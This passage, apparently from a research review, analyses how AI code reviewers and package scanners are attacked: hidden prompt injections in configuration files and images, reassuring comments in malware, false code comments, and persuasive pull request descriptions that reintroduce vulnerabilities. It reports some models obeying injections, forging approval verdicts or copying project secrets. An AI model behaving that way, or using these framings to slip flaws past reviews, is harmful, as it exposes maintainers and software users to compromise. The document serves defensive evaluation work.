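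Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the configuration files as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test, followed both. Isbarov and colleagues could not tell whether capability, training or the vendor's instructions explained the difference, and two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend. They also ran each attack only five times. Five failures in five runs are statistically compatible with an attack that works up to 43% of the time, so Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 may be less resistant than their results suggest.

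When the researchers moved two of the attacks on Claude to GitLab, a rival of GitHub, they got the same results. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the attack on the reviewer's judgement also succeeded from the description alone in one of five runs, and the credential theft succeeded in all five. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that Hugging Face's agent treats descriptions and configuration files as equally trustworthy, but they did not inspect the agent.

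Ranking also has little to offer against false claims, because a claim contains no order for a higher-ranking instruction to overrule.

### Cloudflare's experiment

In March 2026, Cloudflare's threat researchers found unusual scripts on Workers, a service that runs customers' small programs on Cloudflare's machines. One script contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI reviewers, in several languages, that the code was harmless. Cloudflare uses language models to look for abuse of the service, so the researchers tested whether such notices worked.

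The first round sent models 2,700 requests, using short excerpts of about 2,000 tokens. The notices mostly backfired, because several of the cheaper models treated them as a sign that the code was malicious. The second round, which Cloudflare published on 29 April, used 100 complete scripts that it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive. Just over half were for phishing, about a third disguised internet traffic, and the rest hosted files or abused streaming. The researchers made 23 variants of each script, inserting between 1 and 1,000 reassuring comments at random points, and asked seven models whether each variant was malicious.

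Cloudflare doesn't name the models. It calls three of them "frontier", meaning flagship systems, and four "non-frontier", meaning faster and cheaper ones. The table gives the share of scripts each model identified as malicious.

| Model | No added comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
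| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Averaged across the seven models, detection was 68% without comments, 67% with twenty and 75% with a thousand. So on average the comments didn't help attackers, and a thousand of them backfired. But the first non-frontier model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. With 100 scripts, a change of a few points could be chance, but a 23-point drop almost certainly isn't. Without comments, this model was the best detector by a wide margin, so a company that chose its scanner by testing it on unaltered malware would have picked the one most vulnerable to the comments.

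The flagship models were more consistent than the cheaper ones, and no flagship model did worse with 20 or 1,000 comments, but they were no better at finding malware to begin with. Because every script in the test was malicious, some of the gains may reflect a tendency to flag any code that contains a notice, even harmless code.

Cloudflare's most alarming finding is that detection fell from a baseline of 67% to 53% when the added comments made up less than 1% of a file. File size probably explains most of this drop. The models caught only 17.6% of scripts larger than 3 megabytes even with no comments added, and in a file that big almost any number of comments stays under 1%. The under-1% group therefore contains a disproportionate number of scripts that the models already missed. Cloudflare also reports results by file size, which avoids this problem. Weighted by the number of scripts in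 each size class, detection was about 67% with no comments, 65% with one and 67% with twenty. File size probably also inflates the 98% to 99% detection rate for files in which comments made up at least a quarter of the content, because only small scripts could reach that share and the models caught nearly all of those anyway.

Script size was a far bigger problem than persuasion. The models found nearly all the malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes. None of them could take in more than 2.8 megabytes of code at once, so they never saw the whole of a script above 3 megabytes. Cloudflare had to shorten 47 of the 100 scripts for at least some models. The models missed some malicious scripts because they never received the harmful lines. Cloudflare says they also missed malicious code that did fit, when thousands of lines of ordinary library code surrounded it.

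The researchers repeated the test with comments in Estonian, Chinese, Russian and Arabic, and the effect of language varied by model. At a thousand comments, Russian raised the third non-frontier model's detection rate from 68% to 82%, and the first frontier model's rate was 76% in English and 83% in each of the other four languages. The second non-frontier model had its highest detection rate with English comments. Cloudflare describes two of the frontier models as biased against Chinese and Arabic, but at a thousand comments their detection rates stayed within four points of their English rates. No language lowered detection across all the models.

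Very large numbers of comments also caused two of the frontier models to sometimes return garbled text or refuse to answer. This is dangerous if the surrounding software blocks a script only when it receives a clear verdict of "malicious", so a review system should treat a missing or unreadable verdict as a failed check.

Cloudflare's report gives a total of 18,400 requests, but 100 scripts, 23 variants and seven models would make 16,100. An eighth model that Cloudflare left out of its tables would account for the difference exactly. It would also explain why there are 789 valid verdicts on the unaltered scripts, when seven models could have produced at most 700. Cloudflare doesn't explain either figure.

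The experiment is only a rough guide to code review. The models judged complete programs, many of them entirely malicious, while the pull requests that Melo and colleagues built each add a single flaw to a legitimate program. A code reviewer also sees a diff and its description, and can often look up the project's other files. Cloudflare adds that its randomly inserted comments may have been cruder than a real attacker's.

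### Material that the reviewer does not read

An attacker can also put the instructions where the reviewer doesn't look. The ASSET Research Group, an academic team, demonstrated this in a proof of concept called GhostCommit. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a pull request that adds an ordinary-looking image containing instructions, and a project guidance file that refers to it. Some AI reviewers did not inspect image files, so they judged the pull request without reading the instructions. The instructions were meant for a separate coding agent that would later work on the project, open the image and copy the project's secrets into the code.

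The reviewer in this attack wrongly approves the pull request because it sees only part of it, not because it follows hidden instructions. A better-trained model would make the same mistake if the harness never showed it the image. Copilot has a similar gap because it skips certain file types.

The outcome of the second stage also depended on the harness. According to Malwarebytes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet followed the hidden instructions when it ran in the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity. It refused in Claude Code, as did every other model the researchers tried there. Any test of a model's resistance to injection therefore partly measures the product the model runs in.

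Malwarebytes' article of 13 July 2026 mentions no fix by the vendors. It advises the vendors' customers to restrict agents' access to secrets, inspect attachments that aren't text, and watch for agents that try to read credentials. Isbarov and colleagues reported the configuration-file attacks to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, waited for the agreed period before publishing, and warn that any of their results may have changed since. They doubt that a lasting fix is simple. Projects need a trusted way to give an agent their own rules, and vendors keep adding new types of file for this purpose, so a project that blocks the current ones may find that the next version of the tool reads others.

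Nakibly and Babo found one platform that already guards against hidden instructions by removing all HTML comments before its agent reads the text. This also removes the hidden settings and notes that projects write for their own agents.

### Malicious packages with text for AI scanners

Attackers have also included text addressed to AI systems in published malware. The text is usually meant for scanners that inspect packages on registries such as npm and PyPI. These scanners work much like code reviewers, but they check finished packages rather than proposed changes.

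*Two Years, 17K Downloads*, by the security company Koi, describes an npm package that posed as an add-on for ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript. The package stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed it. Its author had added a sentence that the program never used, telling an AI reviewer to forget what it knew and vouching for the code. Koi says it doesn't know whether the sentence ever fooled a tool, but the sentence led Koi's own scanner to flag the package. An open-source scanning project had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but npm left the package available for nearly two more years, and it reached almost 17,000 downloads.

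Several cases came to light in June 2026. *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* (2026) reports that the security companies Socket and Endor Labs found malicious packages among biology software on PyPI, with 99 lines of comments before the harmful code. *Hades*, an article on malware of that name, describes packages containing instructions for AI scanners to ignore the code below and report the package as clean. It quotes researchers at the security company StepSecurity, who say such text can produce false verdicts in scanners that pass raw files to a model without isolating them.

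Some of this text instead seems meant to stop the scanner from giving any answer. JFrog analysed a package whose opening lines resembled material that models are trained to refuse to discuss. As in Cloudflare's experiment, the danger depends on what the surrounding software does when the model fails to answer.

None of these accounts documents a scanner that passed a malicious package because of the text. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) includes an assessment that such text can derail weak systems, especially ones that feed the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. Scanners that apply fixed rules, or watch what a program does when it runs, still work. The lack of confirmed successes is weak evidence that the text fails, because a package that fooled every scanner might still be undiscovered.

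### Results for current models

The most direct results for current models come from Nakibly and Babo, who replayed their 43 real attacks against five models in late 2026. They gave each model short instructions for the job the attack targeted, such as sorting issues or reviewing code, and imitation tools that recorded its actions without carrying them out. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra obeyed none of the attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, obeyed eight (19%). When the researchers removed the hidden comments, no model took any of the actions the attackers wanted.

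Luna's failures matter more for approvals than its overall failure rate suggests. Of the 43 attacks, eight tried to forge an agent's verdict, and Luna obeyed four of them, compared with four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. Eight is a small sample, but Luna may be more vulnerable to these attacks because issuing a false verdict looks more like an agent's normal work than running a strange command does. Small models are also the natural choice for software that runs on every submission, because they cost less.

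These results apply only partly to code review. All eight forged-verdict attacks targeted agents that sort incoming issues and pull requests. Only two of the 43 attacks targeted code reviewers, and both sought secrets. The census therefore contains no attempt to make a code reviewer approve a harmful change. It also excludes visible text, commit messages and the code itself, where such attempts may exist. None of the 43 attempts succeeded, but even if they had been independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 8%. They weren't independent, because one account filed eleven of them.

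The attacks also came from whatever people happened to post. Most had not been adapted to the model that received them, and each model responded only once. A patient attacker could revise the text after each failure.

General benchmarks of injection resistance may be even poorer guides. Isbarov and colleagues compared three benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools with 69 matching tests in real workflows, where fourteen attacks succeeded. The best benchmark, AgentDojo, missed ten of these and wrongly predicted eight other successes. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all fourteen. Most of the gap came from details of GitHub's machines, such as where they store credentials, which matter more for theft than for mistaken approval. But the simulations also left out the loading of configuration files with the project's authority, which was how the attacks on judgement worked best. Someone choosing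 a reviewer should therefore test the whole product with the project's actual settings, rather than rely on a score for the model inside it.

### Whether an injection gives the attacker away

Injections can give an attack away, because an honest contributor has no reason to order a reviewer to approve. Such an order is better evidence of bad intent than most flawed code, which could be an accident. The GhostCommit researchers began with an openly worded version of their attack. Cyber Security News reports in *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images* that two AI reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, caught this version at once and rated it high severity. Koi's scanner likewise caught the fake ESLint package because of the sentence meant to protect it.

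In Nakibly and Babo's replay, reviewers that resisted an injection often didn't report it, contrary to what the objection assumes. Sonnet pointed out the injection in 24 of the 43 cases and Haiku in 12, but GPT-5.6 Terra, which obeyed none of them, mentioned only three. Opus mentioned none and returned no answer in 22 cases. If a reviewer silently ignores an injection or fails to respond, the maintainer learns nothing about the contributor, who can try again.

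Attackers don't seem to suffer much from being discovered either. When Nakibly and Babo checked in November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, and only one targeted project had removed the item. Among attackers whose accounts still existed, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time of the attack, so most had not bothered to create a disposable one. Some were probably security researchers, who have less to fear from being identified.

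Automatic alarms would help only if someone checked them. Nakibly and Babo used models to sort the hidden text they found, then removed text that came from projects' own templates. The models had labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but only 32 were real. Many of the false alarms were firm instructions that projects had written for their own agents. A maintainer who received that many warnings would soon stop reading them, and automatic penalties would fall mostly on innocent contributors.

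The objection is strongest against an explicit order in plain text, because a capable model reads it and tells a person. It is much weaker against the configuration file in Isbarov and colleagues' test, which read like a routine division of work between two teams. Many real projects have such rules, so a maintainer would recognise the file as an attack only if they knew that this project didn't.

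## False assurances in code comments

A comment is text inside a program that the computer ignores. Programmers write comments to explain what the code is for, what it assumes about the rest of the program, or why a check that seems to be missing isn't needed. Changing a comment can't make the program safer or more dangerous, but comments are still useful to a security reviewer because many bugs are mismatches between what the code does and what its author meant it to do, and the code alone often doesn't show what the author meant.

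A reviewer can check some comments against the next line of code, but others describe something outside the diff, such as another part of the system that supposedly cleans the input first. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) points out that verifying every such claim could mean repeating whole analyses, so a reviewer has to decide how much to believe. Once merged, a false comment also becomes part of the program, where it can mislead later reviewers, while a pull request's description stays on its own page.

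### Thornton's experiment

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, February 2026) reports a large test of such comments. Thornton, a security professional, wrote 100 programs, most of them 15 to 60 lines long, with one known vulnerability in each. Fifty were in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java.

The programs came in up to eight versions that differed only in their comments. One version had no comments, one had accurate comments that warned of the flaw, one had neutral comments, and one had comments that subtly misdescribed the code. The fifth, which was the main attack, had comments that gave false assurances, such as that someone had already reviewed the code. Thornton's printed example also includes an instruction not to report the flaw, so it is partly a prompt injection. The last three versions were more elaborate: one had fake records of a security review,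 one had long commentary on the harmless parts, and one had false arguments that cited real standards.

Five commercial models were tested on all eight kinds. Three open models, which anyone can download, were tested only on the bare code and the main attack. Of the 9,366 main evaluations, 417 failed, mostly because one service was unreliable. The central comparison uses 773 pairs of verdicts, each pair on the same program, one with the false assurance and one without.

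### The paired test

Because each model judged the same programs twice, Thornton could use McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no results. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model judges 100 programs with and without a comment. It finds 80 flaws both times and misses 10 both times. Those 90 programs don't affect the test's result because their verdicts didn't change. Among the other 10, the model finds nine flaws only without the comment and one only with it. If the comment made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Ten tosses split at least as unevenly as nine to one only about 2% of the time (p = 0.02), so chance is a poor explanation for the drop from 89 detections to 81.

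Now suppose that 40 verdicts change, 24 for the worse and 16 for the better. Detection again falls by eight points, but 40 coin tosses split at least this unevenly about 27% of the time. The same drop is weak evidence here because this model's verdicts vary so much anyway.

These are Thornton's actual results for the main attack:

| Model | Found in bare code | Found with false assurance | Newly missed | Newly found | p |
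|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 94% | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 92% | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 92% | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89% | 93% | 1 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96% | 92% | 5 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 72% | 71% | 12 | 11 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (open) | 70% | 72% | 10 | 12 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B (open) | 53% | 58% | 12 | 17 | 0.46 |

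No model's result came close to statistical significance. Detection fell by about four percentage points at worst and rose by five at best. (Thornton's summary reverses the signs, because it reports the change in the share of flaws missed, −5 to +4, as the change in detection.) Across the eight models, 48 verdicts got worse and 53 got better.

The open models missed far more flaws than the commercial ones, but the comments didn't make them noticeably worse. The gap of 17 points or more between the two groups matters more to a project choosing a reviewer than the comments' effect.

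Other kinds of comments also had little effect on the commercial models. Comments that openly warned of the flaw raised detection by at most three points. Comments that subtly misdescribed the code lowered detection by one to four points for all five models. This effect was more consistent than that of the outright assurances, but it could still be due to chance.

### Why security language seemed to help

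The three elaborate kinds of comment hardly raised detection rates when Thornton compared the same 30 programs with and without them. They had appeared to backfire because detection rates with them were mostly higher than the bare-code rates, by 2 to 11 points. But Thornton had added these comments only to the first 30 programs, while the bare-code rates came from all 100. The 30 included no Java, the language in which the models did worst. According to Thornton, the commercial models found 98% of the flaws in these 30 programs without any comments, against 90.5% in the other 70.

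The easy subset also weakens Thornton's conclusion that elaborate comments work no better than simple ones. Three of the five models had found every flaw in that subset, and comments are probably least likely to make a model dismiss the flaws it finds most easily.

Thornton's figures for the subset also contradict each other. A separate list of the most frequently missed flaws includes three from the first 30 programs, one of them in Java. Three or four of the five commercial models missed each of these flaws in bare code. The list can't be right if the subset has no Java and three models missed nothing in it. If the list is correct, the models found at most 93% of the flaws in the subset, and selection explains much less of the apparent benefit.

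### How far the result reaches

A later paper, *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), treats it as settled, citing earlier research, that leading models have become resilient to adversarial comments. Thornton's experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The paper itself studies context outside the code and finds that it still changes verdicts.

Thornton's study could have missed a modest effect. Thornton treats a five-point rise in misses as the smallest that would matter in practice, but five new misses and no new detections give p = 0.06, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The open models changed their verdicts so often that they would have needed a net rise of 11 to 13 points to reach significance.

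An average near zero can also hide real effects on particular programs, which matter more than the average to an attacker with one flaw to hide. Each model judged each version once under each set of instructions, so we can't tell which changes the comments caused and which were random. Three commercial models missed the same Java authorisation flaw when the false assurance was present, which looks less like chance. An average across models can likewise hide a model that is easily fooled, like the cheap one in Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026).

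The scoring may have hidden some harm. A program counted a flaw as found if the model's answer contained a keyword for that type of flaw. A false assurance may name the flaw it denies, so a model that believes the denial and repeats it can be credited with a detection. Bare code has no comment to repeat, so this error doesn't cancel out between the two versions, although Thornton argues that any scoring bias does because the same keywords apply to both. Thornton checked 74 answers and found one such case among the 14 answers about code with elaborate comments. That sample is too small to rule out a rate of one in five, and even a rate of a few percent would be as large as the effects in the table.

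All 100 programs were vulnerable, so the study couldn't measure how often the models raise false alarms. Some models may have flagged the vulnerable code despite the comments only because they flag nearly everything, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues.

The programs were also easier to review than most real code. They were short, and Thornton had confirmed that static analysis could detect every flaw. The models were told to look for vulnerabilities, whereas many AI reviewers must also judge style, speed and correctness, and then decide whether to approve. In a large project, the code needed to test a comment's claim may be in a file the reviewer never opens. Thornton advises against removing comments before review, mainly because DeepSeek Chat's score then fell from 93% back to 89%. However, the original four-point gain could easily have been chance. Adding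 static-analysis results helped more than removing comments.

### Comments when a model writes code

Thornton contrasts these small effects with attacks on code-writing models, which reportedly succeed 75% to 100% of the time, but the comparison is weaker than those figures suggest. The 75% figure comes from *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (Zeng, Go and colleagues, 2025), which tested small open models using example code containing hidden strings of characters that mean nothing to people. The 100% figure comes from a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, not code.

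Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) provide later and better evidence in *Hidden in the Comments*. They asked ten open models to complete unfinished programs. When a comment in the program called for something insecure, 77% to 92% of the completions contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 2% to 5% on ordinary tasks. The two sets of tasks were different, so the comments may not explain the whole gap, but they probably explain most of it.

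In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison and found smaller effects. They had Copilot and Cursor complete 1,000 Python files with and without a piece of commented-out flawed code. The flawed comment increased the number of defective completions by 21% to 25% on average, depending on the tool and model, and by 58% at most. The average increase was 9 to 13 percentage points, at least twice the largest harmful change in Thornton's table. Harmless commented-out code had a smaller effect. Only 207 of the 1,000 original defects were security vulnerabilities, and the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

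The difference between writing and reviewing makes sense. Programmers use comments to tell a coding assistant what to write next, so it is meant to follow them, and there is no finished code yet to contradict them. A reviewer has the finished code, so a false comment has to outweigh what that code shows. Still, these studies didn't give the same models the same comments in both roles. The models that Munir and colleagues tested had at most 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), fewer than any open model in Thornton's study, so some of the contrast may come from the models rather than the task.

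The contrast also gives reviewers a reason to object to a false comment even when it hasn't fooled them, because a coding assistant may later read the merged comment and act on it.

### Comments adapted to the reviewer

Thornton wrote the comments once and never revised them in response to a model's answers. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found in July 2026 that adaptive comments, which are revised in this way, defeated four detectors built on small or older models in more than 90% of cases, compared with 3% to 17% for a fixed comment. Gong and colleagues later tried the adaptive method on reviewers using Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, but it succeeded in 2 of 159 cases (1.3%) against each.

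Newer models may be harder to persuade, but the two tests also differed in other ways. The reviewers in the later test could check a claim by running the code. Their cases covered 84 types of weakness in eight languages, while the detectors in the earlier test faced only two types of memory error in C and C++. The later cases also undid published fixes, which the models might have remembered from training, whereas the earlier test used newly written code.

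The attacker in the earlier test also had many more attempts at each flaw. Extra attempts help even if the comments are no better, because the detector's verdicts vary. A detector that misses a flaw one time in twenty has a 64% chance of missing it at least once in twenty tries.

Differences in counting probably explain little of the gap between the two studies' results. Wu and Nita-Rotaru counted only flaws that the detector had caught before they added a comment. Gong and colleagues counted every case, which if anything raises the attacker's success rate, because a flaw that the reviewer would have missed anyway counts as a success. Their exploit check should have disqualified few approvals, since a comment doesn't change how the code runs.

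Neither study changed the model, the tools, the type of flaw and the number of attempts one at a time. A useful next test would repeat the later experiment with the same models but without letting them run code. Until someone runs that test, a project whose reviewer only reads the code shouldn't assume that the 1% figure applies to it.

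## Persuasive descriptions of harmful changes

A diff that removes a security check looks suspicious until someone explains the removal, which the author normally does in the metadata. An attacker can exploit this by framing the same diff in a way that changes the reviewer's judgement.

Framing describes a harmful change persuasively, without giving the model orders, as prompt injection does, or hiding the harmful lines, as obfuscation does. A reviewer may correctly report that the change deletes a check, then approve the deletion because the description says another part of the program does the same job. Even a true description can influence the review. For example, a remark that false alarms slow a project down can make a model less willing to report a problem.

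Thornton tested false code comments, which are closely related to persuasive descriptions. (Some studies, including the one by Alexopoulos and colleagues, count code comments as part of the metadata.) But his models evaluated finished programs, so there was no change to justify. In a pull request, the reviewer must decide whether a change is reasonable, and the person who wants it accepted supplies the reasons.

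### Telling a model that the code is safe

Alexopoulos and colleagues measured the effect in a preliminary experiment on single files. They asked the six models about 247 vulnerable files and 250 repaired ones, using five different wordings, for a total of 14,910 queries. One wording was neutral, two suggested that the code had a flaw, and two suggested that it had none. In each pair, one wording was mild and the other was firm. The firm wordings named the type of flaw. The median file was 707 lines long, and the median repair changed five of them.

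The table shows the share of files that each model flagged as vulnerable under the neutral wording and under the firm assurance that the code was safe.

| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral | Repaired files, neutral | Vulnerable files, told safe | Repaired files, told safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
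| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 79.4% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 71.2% |

When asked the neutral question, GPT-4o-mini flagged vulnerable files at a high rate, but it also flagged nearly all the repaired ones, so its answers were almost no help in identifying vulnerable files. Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged both groups at exactly the same rate. Because these models had very little ability to tell the files apart, the misleading assurance could hardly reduce it, but it did change how readily they flagged files.

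Three models distinguished vulnerable files from repaired ones better after the assurance. The gap between the two groups grew from about 2 percentage points to 21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 8 to 18 for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 3 to 13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. This may be because the firm assurance specified the type of flaw being denied, which gave the models something specific to check for.

The assurance also raised the share of flagged vulnerable files in which the models named the real flaw, from 54.0% to 61.5% for Opus and from 42.4% to 58.5% for Sonnet. The paper doesn't point this out, but multiplying these shares by the detection rates shows that Opus found the real flaw in about 52% of the vulnerable files without the assurance and 55% with it, and Sonnet in about 41% and 44%. So for these two models the assurance mostly removed flags that they had raised for the wrong reason. GPT-4o-mini,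 by contrast, found the real flaw in only 8 of the 247 files after being told they were safe.

A flag can stop a merge even if the reviewer gives the wrong reason for it, so an attacker benefits whenever the reviewer drops a flag. But if a reviewer flagged nearly everything, maintainers would learn to ignore it, and its flags would eventually stop few merges.

Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 240 of the flags on repaired files and judged 181 to be mistaken. In most of those, the model had overlooked a check in the code or misstated how the code behaves. But 57.5% of the sampled flags from Opus pointed to other real bugs. If that share holds for all its flags on repaired files, its actual false alarm rate was about 37% rather than 88%, though the sample included only 40 Opus flags.

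Opus's seven-point drop in detection is probably real, but small. The paper marks it as statistically insignificant, but its test treats the two sets of verdicts as if they came from different files. A paired test like McNemar's would give a p-value of about 0.01 even in the least favourable case the percentages allow, before any correction for the many comparisons.

The main reason for caution about the experiment is that the researchers put the assurance in the question itself, which an outside attacker doesn't get to write. In later tests on deployed review tools, they found that stock assurances in the pull request had almost no effect, while descriptions revised after each rejection had a large one. The experiment therefore shows that the weakness exists but gives little idea of how far an outside attacker can exploit it.

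### One change, fifteen descriptions

SEVRA-BENCH, from June 2026, puts the claims in pull request titles and descriptions, which an attacker could write. Melo and colleagues reversed 150 historical security fixes from ten common classes of flaw. They had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write titles and descriptions for the reversals in 15 styles, producing 2,250 pull requests. The reviewers could read and search the project's files but not run them. Their instructions didn't mention security, which makes the test harder than Thornton's.

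#### The effect of keeping only hard cases

Before the main test, two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, reviewed all 2,250 pull requests. Melo and colleagues dropped the 1,188 that both models rejected, leaving 1,062. This filtering saves money and focuses the test on difficult cases, but it makes every reviewer look worse than it would on the full set.

The filtering lowers the measured refusal rates of the two small models most, because they are also among the eight reviewers in the main test. Each retained case had been approved by at least one of them, so their refusal rates on those cases averaged at most 50% in the filtering run. If one of them refuses 35% of the retained cases in the main test, adding back the 1,188 cases it had already refused brings its rate on the full set to about 69%. The same calculation isn't possible for the other six models, because they were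 not tested on the discarded cases.

Filtering also distorts the comparison between descriptions. The small models caught most pull requests presented as simple tidying, so the few that passed the filter probably contain flaws that are hard to spot under any description. Pull requests that claimed earlier approval passed much more often, and they include flaws that are easier to spot. The difference between weak and strong descriptions was therefore probably larger in the full set than the published rates suggest.

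The benchmark also has no blank or honest description to serve as a baseline. All 15 descriptions are deceptive in some way, so the benchmark can rank them against each other but can't measure how many flaws the same reviewers would have missed without persuasion.

#### Which claims worked

Melo and colleagues sort the descriptions into four groups by what a reviewer would need in order to check them.

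| What the description relies on | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facts visible in the diff | The change only tidies the code, or new tests cover it | Reviewers often noticed the mismatch |
| Facts elsewhere in the project | The change repairs a bug, removes a redundant check or improves security | Bug-fix claims were among the most effective, security claims the least |
| Facts outside the project | Someone has already approved the change, or another package requires it | The most effective group against weaker models |
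| Pressure or distraction | Urgency, dense jargon, or an AI author | Results depended heavily on the model |

The weaker reviewers refused fewer than 35% of the retained pull requests that cited an earlier approval or a compatibility requirement, but more than half of those that presented the change as a security improvement. Every diff in both groups undid a security fix.

Claims that a reviewer can't check seem to work better than claims that the diff contradicts. If a description promises new tests and the diff contains none, a model can detect the mismatch without understanding the vulnerability. GPT-5.4-nano often rejected pull requests for this reason. When a description instead cites a decision made elsewhere, the diff neither supports nor contradicts the claim, and the weaker models tended to accept it.

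Whether the reviewer could see contrary evidence explains the results for the table's second group better than the group's label does. The group combines claims of a bug fix with claims of improved security because both supposedly depend on the rest of the project. But a diff that visibly deletes a safety check contradicts the claim that it makes the program safer, while a claim that the old check broke something for users is hard to rule out without running the program.

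The results might reflect how plausible each description is rather than whether the reviewer can check it, and the benchmark can't fully separate these explanations. A claim that the change was already approved is believable for almost any diff, but a claim that it only tidies the code isn't believable when the diff alters what the program does. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that some descriptions suit some diffs badly. Separating the explanations would require people to rate how believable each description is for its diff, followed by a comparison of equally believable claims that differ only in whether the reviewer can check them.

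Claiming that a change had already been approved was the most effective description against GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. GLM-5 rejected more than 80% of the changes it approved this way when they came with other descriptions. This is weak evidence that the description made the difference, because each reviewer saw each combination of change and description only once and GLM-5 refused most cases anyway. Even if its approvals had been scattered at random, it would still have rejected most of the changes it approved under one description when they came with others. GLM-5's lower refusal rate for claims of earlier approval is better evidence that the description mattered.

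Some claims couldn't be checked, partly because the tests used a private copy of the project and the descriptions cited issues and reviews that didn't exist. On a live project, an approval leaves a record that a reviewer connected to the issue tracker could look for. A maintainer setting up such a reviewer should have it disregard any cited decision it hasn't found, and confirm that any approval it does find covers the diff under review.

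#### Differences between models

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 were the strongest reviewers for every class of flaw, and their refusal rates stayed above roughly 70% for every description. The other five models' rates were about 20 points lower on average and varied much more. When descriptions pressed for a quick decision, the refusal rate of Grok Code Fast, a coding model from xAI, fell to 10%, while DeepSeek V4-Flash refused 80% of the changes. The urgent tone seems to have prompted the DeepSeek model to reason for longer.

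Melo and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on checking the author's claims about a change as much as on knowing about vulnerabilities. Their data on tool use only partly support this. GPT-5.5 did search the project extensively, but DeepSeek V4-Flash used its tools even more and still finished in the weaker group. Claude Opus 4.7 made about as many tool calls as Grok Code Fast, the worst performer overall. The number of searches is a crude measure, since a model may look in the wrong places, or find the right file and misread it. Still, a project can't assume that a reviewer that searches more is harder to persuade.

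The two best models also differed in how they reported the problems they found. Claude Opus 4.7 explicitly flagged the submission as an apparent deception or deliberate attempt to reintroduce a vulnerability in about a quarter of its reviews, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%. As with hidden instructions, maintainers need an explicit warning to know that they should check the same person's other submissions.

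#### Rejections that don't mention security

The benchmark measures how often each reviewer refused a pull request and how often its stated reason identified the security problem. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 identified the problem in more than 80% of cases for SQL injection and code injection, where an attacker's input runs as commands. Rates were far lower for memory errors. When a change let a program read past the end of a block of memory, every model except GPT-5.5 identified the security problem less than half the time.

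Part of this gap comes from strict scoring. A language model judged the reviewers' reasons and gave credit only if they identified how the flaw could be exploited. Many reviewers correctly wrote that removing a bounds check would allow out-of-bounds reads, but didn't say what an attacker could do with them. A maintainer reading that comment would still know which line was wrong and why. The low rates for memory errors therefore exaggerate how often reviewers rejected a change without understanding it.

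A rejection based only on the description, such as a complaint about missing tests, is worrying because a better description might get the same code approved. Anyone comparing reviewers should read a sample of rejections and check whether each would still make sense if the description were blank.

Melo and colleagues suggest that reviewers could do worse on unpublished flaws, since the flaws in the benchmark may have been in the models' training data. The benchmark also doesn't cover attackers who revise a description after a rejection.

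### Context that nobody meant as an attack

Context can sway a reviewer without any deception. Real review tools receive the author's name, the results of earlier scans and the project's own instructions, all of which can make code seem more or less trustworthy. In a study first released in June 2026, Shahriar and colleagues kept the code fixed and changed one of these details at a time. They used 435 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions, plus 1,242 vulnerable pieces of Java and 970 of Python. They tested eight models, five open and three commercial.

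Each detail came in a reassuring and an alarming version. The table shows the share of vulnerable C and C++ functions each model flagged with the alarming version minus the share it flagged with the reassuring version, in percentage points. A negative number means the model flagged more functions with the reassuring version.

| Detail that changed | Five open models, average | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
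|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author: junior developer or senior security engineer | 18 | −4 | −1 | 4 |
| Stakes: harm from a missed flaw or delay from a false alarm | 29 | 21 | 14 | 20 |
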